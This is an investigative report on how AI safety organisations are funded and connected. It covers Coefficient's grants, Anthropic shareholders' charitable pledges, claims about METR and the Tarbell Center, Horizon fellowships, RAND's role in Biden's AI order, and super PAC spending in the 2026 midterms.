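The Future of Life Institute owes its wealth to a single gift, made in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He gave it coins of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, worth about $665 million on paper, although the institute probably could not have sold so many at the quoted price. That paper value is more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 together. The gift allowed the institute to campaign and make grants without asking Moskovitz for money.

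FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, briefly looked like a third large source of funding. Its Future Fund opened in February 2022 and by September had committed about $160 million to causes that included AI and pandemics. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some grantees never received money they had budgeted for. The collapse left the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

No complete register of AI safety donations exists, so any figure for Coefficient's share is an estimate. The share is Coefficient's commitments divided by the sum of those commitments and all other private donations. The table shows how the share changes with the amount assumed for other donors.

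| Year | Coefficient's commitments | Its share if others gave $50 million | If others gave $150 million | If others gave $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | 77% | 53% | 36% |
| 2025 | $351 million | 88% | 70% | 54% |
| 2026 | about $1 billion | 95% | 87% | 77% |

For 2024, $150 million is a reasonable guess for the other donors, since Tallinn alone gave about a third of that. If that is right, Coefficient supplied a little over half the private money in 2024 and, if the other donors gave the same amount the next year, 70% in 2025. The 2026 figure is the least reliable because it includes so many multi-year grants. All these estimates exclude government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

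Funding is heavily concentrated for a field that tries to advise governments. If Coefficient's staff misjudge which dangers are serious, few other donors can afford to correct the mistake.

### Compared with what AI companies spend

Funding for AI safety is still tiny compared with the AI industry's. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, using the company's securities filing, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, apparently a narrower category, in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Anthropic's sale of shares in November brought in another $81.3 billion, about 80 times what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in the whole year.

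However, the comparison is a poor measure of political influence. Anthropic spends most of its money on chips and electricity rather than on influencing policy, while a few million dollars can pay for a policy institute or a class of journalism fellows. Spending on lobbying and elections is a better measure of the two sides' political strength.

### Early money for OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety donors helped finance two of the companies they now worry about. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Scribner notes. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, so the grant bought no shares, but it came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a *New York Times* article that Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic's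 Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Critics can fairly say the grant helped a future leader of the AI race, but it gives the donors no financial reason to want OpenAI to succeed today.

Anthropic is different because the donors bought shares in it. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in its first funding round in May 2021, which raised $124 million, according to an investment memo by Galileo Research (2026). FTX put in $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in April 2022. That was about three times what the FTX Future Fund committed to charity, and 71% of the total raised in the two rounds. People close to EA provided much of Anthropic's early funding, though it might have found other investors.

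FTX's Anthropic stake no longer supports anyone in the field, because its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors. Longterm Wiki reports that in 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved Anthropic shares worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. They cannot spend that money on themselves, which weakens the theory that they promote fear of AI to get richer. But they still have a say in how it is given away, so their influence grows as the shares rise.

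Moskovitz also served as a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. He told the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety", and in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut he worried on social media that the company is advancing too quickly for society to control. An investor trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to say that then. He still has a conflict of interest, because the charitable funds he helps to direct gain when Anthropic grows.

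### Pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff

Moskovitz may soon be a minor donor by comparison. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three pools of Anthropic shares meant for charity:

- The company has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- About half the staff take part in a donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for one for newer staff. At $95 a share, the employees' pledges came to an estimated $23 billion and the company's match to $53 billion.
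- The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83.

At that price the first two pools were worth roughly $136 billion, bringing the total to about $248 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $2.5 billion, more than twice Coefficient's commitments for 2026. The Bull Moose Project's alarm about future money was reasonable in this respect, and its figure of $37.8 billion in pledges now looks low.

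Much of the money may never reach AI safety groups, or may arrive late. In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled on recipients. The founders may have to wait up to a year before selling shares, and most other holders up to 180 days. Donors can also leave shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no payout deadline. The value also changes quickly. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price and gave a figure almost a third lower than the one Canelakes reported a month later.

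Still, nonprofits are already planning around the money. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes charities preparing to expand, and Coefficient gives a possible "wave of new philanthropic funding" as one reason to help its grantees grow now. A group that hopes for a gift from Anthropic's staff next year has a reason to soften its criticism this year, and no grant database would record that incentive. Accusers who focus on past grants have mostly overlooked this problem.

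The prospect of donations has not silenced everyone in the field, though groups that held back would be harder to notice. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies to oppose them. The article appeared on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, one day after the Center for AI Safety joined a public attack on the company. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports a bitter split between Anthropic and the movement that helped create it.

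### Testing the claim about METR and the Tarbell Center

On 14 September 2026 Kevin Bass (kevinnbass, 2026) said on X that he had audited Anthropic's finances, and he called for a congressional investigation. In his account, Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, where they grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion and became most of its portfolio. He said the foundation funds METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms. Bass argued that both therefore need Anthropic's shares to keep rising, and concluded that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll".

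The claim about the shares is roughly right. Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle, although Longterm Wiki does not identify that vehicle as the Good Ventures Foundation. A fifteenfold rise is plausible for a company that investors valued at about $1.5 trillion in November. It is less certain that the shares make up most of the portfolio. The foundation had $7.9 billion in June 2024, before the reported transfer. If those assets kept their value, $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock would make up about 49% of the new total.

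That older $7.9 billion also weakens the claim that the network would collapse without Anthropic. It could have covered 21 years of payments at the foundation's 2024 level, or about eight years at $1 billion a year. The field had a rich donor before Anthropic's shares were worth much, though a crash in those shares would probably force Coefficient to abandon some of its expansion.

Nothing in METR's account of its funding supports the statement that Good Ventures pays for it today. METR's website names about a dozen institutional supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient or Good Ventures. The list ends with "many others", so their absence doesn't prove that they gave nothing, and Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for METR's parent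 body, the Alignment Research Center. METR also says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies.

Money from AI company employees and shareholders could still reach METR indirectly in two ways. First, METR receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. It refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", but an employee who gives to a pooled fund doesn't choose the recipients, so the rule may not cover such gifts. Second, METR receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and much of that fund's money comes from Tallinn. Because Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first round, he is a better-documented link between METR and Anthropic's shareholders than Moskovitz, the example Bass chose.

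It is harder to tell how much METR depends on any one of these donors. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile based on tax data, gives METR's 2025 revenue as $13.6 million, with no source providing half or more, and its operating budget as $8.2 million. The difference would cover about eight months of work, so METR could probably keep operating for a while after losing a single donor.

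AI companies give METR a large amount of free use of their models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Bass's post would have been stronger had he started there. METR's founder also wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR has since ruled out such gifts.

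Bass's claims about Tarbell are better supported. Coefficient gave Tarbell $816,000 in November 2024, according to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2026). Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists other donors from the same circle, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records that the Survival and Flourishing Fund also offered to match up to $200,000 in gifts from others.

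The $816,000 arrived before Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares in 2025, so the later rise in those shares cannot have paid for it. The Future of Life Institute's fortune came from Buterin's cryptocurrency. Tarbell clearly depends on donors who worry about AI, which is a good reason for readers to want its funding disclosed, but it depends much less on Anthropic's share price.

| Possible link to Anthropic | METR | Tarbell Center |
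|---|---|---|
| Payment from the company | None, by METR's account, but free use of models | None among its listed funders |
| Direct grant from Coefficient | None listed, though its parent body received about $1.5 million in 2022 | $816,000 in November 2024 |
| Money through pooled funds | Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden | EA Infrastructure Fund |
| Another donor who invested in Anthropic | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, through the same fund |

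Bass also wrote that Tarbell "publishes AI Doom articles" in *The Verge*, *Science*, *TIME* and elsewhere. In fact, Tarbell pays fellows up to $70,000 while they work in a host newsroom, whose editors decide what to publish. Its director, Cillian Crosson, told the *Washington Examiner* for its article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that fellows and newsrooms have "complete autonomy". Crosson would have reason to say this whether or not it was true. A better test would be to compare fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat, since a programme can influence coverage through the people it selects without editing their drafts.

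The motives Bass describes also conflict. If METR needed Anthropic's shares to rise, it would have a reason to reassure investors that the company's models were safe. Bass answers that frightening claims raise the share price by making the models seem powerful. That may be true of some warnings, but he offers no evidence that investors reacted to METR's reports this way.

### Influence without instructions

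Coefficient openly describes how it shapes the field. It encourages grantees to submit bigger plans, helps found organisations it thinks should exist, and recruits potential founders, including staff of AI companies, through its Project Tailwind programme. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A few dozen people therefore have great power over which questions researchers study, even if none of them asks for a particular answer.

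Money from Anthropic's staff could have a similar effect even without a central office. Employees who read the same research, know the same people and own shares in the same company may well favour similar groups, and groups that want the company shut down would probably receive little. The effect would be weaker if staff disagree, as some do, and a few may give to Anthropic's critics. Once the donations begin, anyone will be able to use published grant lists to add up how much goes to groups that oppose the company.

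A grant agreement that let a donor approve findings, or a message asking for a conclusion to change, would be evidence that funders instruct the groups they support. It could also be a clue if funding regularly stopped after groups criticised Coefficient or Anthropic, though a single lapsed grant would mean little, since grantmakers turn down old grantees for many reasons. Long grants give groups some protection. In September 2025, the research group FAR.AI received $28.7 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* (2026), so it can criticise its funder in the first year and still have money in the second.

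Payments are even weaker evidence of sincerity, but their dates help a little. Yudkowsky's institute was worried about AI eleven years before Open Philanthropy made the subject an official focus, so Open Philanthropy's money cannot explain how the worry began. The same check is impossible for an organisation like Resolution, which started with a $160 million grant, so one would have to look at what its researchers wrote before Coefficient paid them.

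## Career and membership records: how people move between funders, companies and government

People in the AI safety community often share past employers as well as donors. Some have worked for a funder, an AI company and a government within a few years, and a few have held posts in two of them at once. The "sprawling network" that Wang and other accusers describe includes these personal ties as well as the money. Many of the ties are easy to confirm, because fellowship programmes advertise, funders publish their grants and senior officials' careers are public.

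### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a Washington nonprofit that places specialists in AI and biotechnology in government offices and think tanks, and pays them while they work there. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) brought fellowships of this kind to public attention, and Horizon's is the best known. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, worked briefly as a contractor at OpenAI and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalls that CSET found it risky to hire people who knew the technology but had no policy experience. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to host a trial fellowship to train such people, and paid almost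 $3 million for the first class in 2022.

Horizon has since found other donors, though the public cannot identify many of them. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage donor-advised funds and do not have to name the donor behind each gift. Horizon accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs.

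The notice for the 2027 class, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes four stages:

1. Applicants answer written questions, give references, sit interviews and complete a short paid work test.
2. From January to March, the chosen fellows train part-time and mostly online in how the federal government works and how to write policy memos.
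3. In April and May they approach the offices that interest them. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but the fellow and the host choose each other.
4. From about the summer they work full time for the host, usually for a year, with the possibility of a second.

Horizon pays a mid-level fellow $130,000 a year plus $20,000 in stipends, so a congressional office gets a specialist without paying for one. Senior fellows earn at least $190,000, and junior fellows, who may work only at think tanks, earn $78,000.

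By early 2026 Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. The Washington Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others went to the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the White House and think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. The party split is evidence against a partisan purpose, but any lobby would also want allies in both parties.

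Hosts decide what fellows work on. Zwetsloot's examples included auditing AI tools for fairness and studying Russian biotechnology, and one fellow helped run the government's free Covid test programme. But Horizon's profiles also describe two fellows who worked on export controls on advanced chips, a policy many effective altruists favour. One supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them.

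Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. That description is imprecise, because AI companies do not fund Horizon. However, some fellows have come straight from such companies, and Horizon's largest named donors owned shares in Anthropic. Zwetsloot replied that some of the fellows who had worked at AI companies are "quite critical" of their former employers. Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes and does not screen applicants for ideology.

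Those rules guard against instructions from donors. They have less effect on who applies, since people already worried about AI are more likely to want the job. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation, so the programme does not admit only people with that worry. Its effects can last beyond the fellowship, because over 90% of alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

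### RAND's grants and its part in Biden's order

RAND receives several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from the US government, so its survival doesn't depend on any private donor. Its AI policy work depends more on Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023. Good Ventures' records for 2024 and 2025 each add $2.5 million, and Open Philanthropy gave another $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. These gifts total at least $27 million, not counting Open Philanthropy's $14 million for biosecurity. The money supported a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for studies that policymakers need.

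Open Philanthropy let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, spend all of these gifts as he saw fit, so it left the research questions to RAND. But Open Philanthropy already knew Matheny, who had founded CSET with its support, and it cited his earlier work as a reason for giving.

RAND's influence on President Biden's AI order of October 2023 is well documented. Cruz's letter for the Senate Commerce Committee cites *Politico*'s finding that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section that required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. The Washington Examiner quotes Matheny telling colleagues that month that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action". Two years later, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role"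 in crafting the order and that researchers had given technical expertise when policymakers asked. Both accounts could be true if Matheny's staff did the work, though "technical expertise" understates drafting.

The dates make it hard to argue that Open Philanthropy bought the executive order. It gave RAND $10.5 million in the month Biden signed the order, when RAND had probably finished drafting. Its earlier gift of $5.5 million could have paid for some of the work, but there is no record of Open Philanthropy asking for the reporting rules.

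Cruz had a better case about Matheny's role at Anthropic. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was still one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so he did not stand to profit, but he had a conflict of interest because he owed duties to a company that would have to follow rules his staff had helped write. He left the trust two months later to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

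Matheny also spoke openly about getting effective altruists into government, telling an EA audience in 2017 that even "fairly junior positions" there could "wield incredible influence". An unnamed former Pentagon official told Fox that Matheny had since been "very deliberate about inserting personnel" who shared his fears. RAND answered that he values a wide range of views and wants talented young people to enter public service, and that existential threat is "not the lens" through which it studies AI. The talk is good evidence of what Matheny hoped for in 2017, but settling whether he later hired people for their beliefs would take hiring records or testimony from named colleagues.

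### Four careers

Before joining RAND, Matheny held senior technology posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he recruited Ben Buchanan, a former colleague at Georgetown's CSET, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to records obtained under freedom of information law and reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). His salary was therefore funded by taxpayers rather than by donors, who pay Horizon fellows.

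Buchanan later helped design limits on chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. The newspaper notes that Moskovitz had funded CSET and invested in Anthropic. But Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so helping the company cannot have been the original reason. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper also concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

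Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017 as part of a grant from Open Philanthropy. He was engaged at the time to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy disclosed the engagement when it announced the grant. The couple later married, Daniela Amodei became president of Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company's staff in early 2025. For some time after 2021, a leader of the field's largest funder was married to the president of a company that the funder's grantees studied. Disclosure allowed outsiders to discount Karnofsky's judgement of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it did not remove the conflict of interest.

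Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to his own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and served with Matheny as an Anthropic trustee. In April 2024 he left the trust to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models. Giving up the first post before taking the second is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but he would still have had to judge models built by former colleagues. Any government faces this problem when it hires experts from a small field.

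### Why a small group can look coordinated

Effective altruists have similar demographics as well as similar opinions. Forlini reports that in a 2024 survey of the movement, 68.8% of respondents were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32.4. 70% leaned left and only 4.5% leaned right. About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Forlini observes that these facts make the movement easy to caricature as an elite club. They also help explain why a Republican administration chose it as an opponent.

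The survey is limited because its 2,078 respondents volunteered, nobody knows how well they represent the movement, and many work on poverty or animal welfare. Membership is also hard to define. Daniel Colson, who founded the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, once helped run a project to start EA groups at every college, but by 2023 he was trying to distance himself from the movement, according to Matsakis.

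In a field this small, almost any two people will have an acquaintance in common. Suppose that each of the roughly 1,100 people who work full time on AI safety knows 50 of the others, chosen at random. Any two of them would then share about 2.3 acquaintances on average (50 × 50 ÷ 1,098), and about nine pairs in ten would share at least one. In a field of 100,000 people who each knew 50 others, only about one pair in 40 would. Real friendships cluster by city and employer, so these figures are rough. Even so, an investigator who finds that the heads of two safety groups have a friend in common has learned almost nothing, because most pairs of people in the field would have one too.

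Similar people also act alike without coordinating. If 50 groups read the same forum and fear the same kind of accident, many of them will publish similar warnings within days of such an accident, and from outside this would look much the same as a coordinated campaign. Identical wording in statements that groups claimed to have written separately would be better evidence of coordination than the timing.

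People with the same training may all miss the same objection, so their agreement can do harm even if they didn't coordinate. Scholars who study the field worry more about this kind of shared error than about a conspiracy, which is what accusers usually look for.

### Studies of the field as an epistemic community

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, calls the field an epistemic community and uses an imaginary computer science student to show how such a community grows. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models, then spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. By the end, the student shares the community's beliefs and knows its members, though nobody has given the student orders. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community gains lasting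 influence over debate about AI as such people spread through companies, universities and policy groups.

The study helps explain how the community's beliefs spread, but it cannot determine whether they are true. Physicists and epidemiologists also learn from the same books and recruit their own students, but their claims get more outside checking than AI safety's have before officials act on them. AI safety researchers built much of their intellectual community outside universities, and Transformer suggests they may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

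*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues' work to warn that the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation risks creating a monoculture, in which everyone makes the same mistakes. It proposes a code under which researchers would publicly share their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their own methods. Outsiders could then challenge a close-knit group's claims without its members having to give up their friendships. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field has also broadened since critics complained that its ties to EA and longtermism shut out other voices, and it now includes work on technical governance and on the safety of whole systems rather than single models.

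*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps co-authorship in the two fields. The researchers collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Just over 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields, and when the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors from the map, the share of collaborations within one field rose to almost 91%.

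The ethics researchers were nearly as closed a circle as the safety researchers. Of the collaborations involving safety researchers, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. Most specialists write with people in their own speciality, and the study did not compare this pair of fields with another pair, such as computer vision and robotics. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. The study's definition of safety is also much wider than the community that critics attack. It included 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, almost nine times the number of people who work full time on catastrophic risk, and many of these authors probably have no connection to EA.

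### The same traffic from technology companies

Technology companies and investors have also long exchanged staff with the government, again because too few officials understand the technology. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired a national commission on AI and security until 2021 while he owned a large stake in Google's parent company. David Sacks came to the White House from venture capital and worked under ethics waivers that let him keep some of his technology investments. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, was a managing partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm. In July 2026 he told graduates of a government-run technology fellowship that "this government has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Zwetsloot says Horizon exists because of the same shortage.

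Personal financial stakes deserve the most concern, though this does not excuse the safety community. An official who owns shares in a company can gain personally from a decision that favours it. Horizon fellows usually have no such stake, but they may hope for a later job with another group that Horizon's donors support. Government fellowships avoid the problem of private salaries because taxpayers fund them and no donor decides which offices get help. If Congress paid for enough technical staff of its own, it would need Horizon and the companies less.

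Career records can show that two people had the chance to influence each other, and sometimes that one of them had duties on both sides of a decision, as Matheny did in October 2023. They cannot show whether such ties have made effective altruists too friendly to AI companies, as Williams believes. A researcher could test whether a placement changed policy by comparing an office's bills and letters from before and after a fellow arrived with those of similar offices that had no fellow. Offices already interested in AI are the most likely to ask for a fellow, so the comparison would have to account for that prior interest.

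## Lobbying and election spending on both sides

Grants and fellowships influence policy slowly, if at all. Election spending is more direct, and in the 2026 midterms both sides of the AI debate spent tens of millions of dollars supporting or attacking candidates for Congress. Political committees had to report much of this spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). By early November the safety side had spent more on candidates than the other side. Most of the money raised by its largest group came from donors the group has not had to name.

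### How super PACs and undisclosed nonprofits work

A super PAC may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on advertisements for or against a candidate, as long as it does not coordinate with any candidate. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) links the growth of such spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*.

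A "social welfare" nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains that such a group may work on elections as long as that is not most of what it does. If it buys campaign advertisements itself, it must report them to the FEC. If it gives the money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor. A person who gives $1 million to a nonprofit, which then gives $1 million to a super PAC, can therefore help pay for a campaign without the public learning who they are, a practice critics call dark money.

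Companies report lobbying separately from election spending, in quarterly filings that give one total for all subjects. Meta and Nvidia lobby on taxes and trade as well as AI, so those totals don't show how much they spend on AI policy. Election filings allow a fairer comparison, but they leave out lobbying, which large companies have practiced for decades.

### Leading the Future and other industry groups

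The largest industry group, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to Fortune (2025), it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and its positions were close to those of David Sacks. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

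The two super PACs tell voters very different things. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI. The safety side also backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump. Voters could not have guessed from these advertisements that the groups paying for them were in a dispute over AI regulation.

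The amount Leading the Future has raised is uncertain. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Koltai, citing FEC filings, puts the figure at $125 million. She also reports that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million and that the whole network ended the campaign with a little over $20 million. Those two amounts fall about $50 million short of $125 million, so the fundraising totals are less reliable than the records of what the network spent on candidates.

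The network lost momentum in the autumn. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it reported no new donations between July and September. An aide to the investor Ron Conway said that Conway regretted giving to it. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, contrary to its founders' aims.

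Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, says that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The allegation is unproven, but super PACs can evidently disclose their donors and still leave the public unsure whom they paid.

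Other industry money is harder to total. Meta funds its own super PACs, one of which had spent about $1.3 million in Texas by 23 February, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Meta and Google also back a committee that works on California legislative races, which FEC totals do not cover.

Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4), pledged the most money, $100 million, but has the least visible activity. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported its launch in March under Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. Sacks welcomed it. In April an officer filed papers to dissolve the group and withdrew them 11 minutes later. Almost three months after the launch, Transformer found no election spending by the group, and a video it had posted on YouTube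 had 15 views. A spokesperson said that reports about its spending were still accurate. A 501(c)(4) can spend on advocacy for months before it has to publish anything, but so far the $100 million is only a pledge and does not belong in a total of industry spending.

### The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

Some of the industry's allies may have paid for support that looked spontaneous. In January 2026, about a dozen conservative accounts on X, several with more than a million followers, attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act within a 27-hour period. The bill, which had received little attention, would let Congress review sales of advanced AI chips to hostile countries, much as it reviews arms sales. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found many repeated phrases in the posts. Seven accounts said the bill would "strip" Trump of power, three named the same Democratic leader,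 and two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Several presented the bill as a Democratic plot, although its sponsor and all its co-sponsors were Republicans.

The best evidence of a shared source is that two accounts wrote "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I. That mistake is easy to copy, and two people are unlikely to make it independently, so at least two of the accounts probably worked from the same text. The phrase "AI race" is much weaker evidence, because conservatives use it constantly and the investigators picked out these posts for their similarity.

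It is not known who wrote that text or whether anyone paid for the posts. Several of the accounts had earlier promoted films or causes linked to Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers for posts. Model Republic says this does not prove payment, and that members of a close political circle could have shared talking points for free. Nvidia had the clearest commercial interest. It was lobbying to sell chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the bill and had met Trump about export controls the month before. Neither Nvidia nor Influenceable answered questions, but these were sent on a Friday night, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence.

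The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, publishes Model Republic, so the accuser belongs to the safety side. However, anyone can check its evidence by reading the posts, and the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, repeated the findings.

A few weeks later, Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* described a similar burst of posts against a Florida bill on data centres. He added that one participant in the January campaign had been a recruiter for Influenceable, but he still had no record of a payment. The posts had little apparent effect on the bill's first committee, which approved it by 24 votes to 1.

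Johnston's case is stronger than most of the astroturfing charges against safety groups because it includes copied text. But as with those charges, nobody has found the sponsor.

### Public First Action and Anthropic's conditions

Two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action, the main safety group in the elections, to counter Leading the Future. It is a 501(c)(4) that supports three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and Public First, which backs both. By Koltai's count, it gave them $24.3 million in total. It copied Leading the Future's structure almost exactly, except that it put a nonprofit at the top.

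That difference hides the donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group said at the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. At least $60 million, or three-quarters, therefore came from others. A few safety donors have appeared in FEC filings because they gave to the super PACs directly. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money in May, and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) notes that this money is available for campaigns. But the law does not require Public First Action to disclose who gave most of its money, so outsiders cannot check whether it came from a few billionaires or many smaller donors.

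When Anthropic announced its first gift of $20 million in February 2026, it said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the gift as money for candidates. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that both gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

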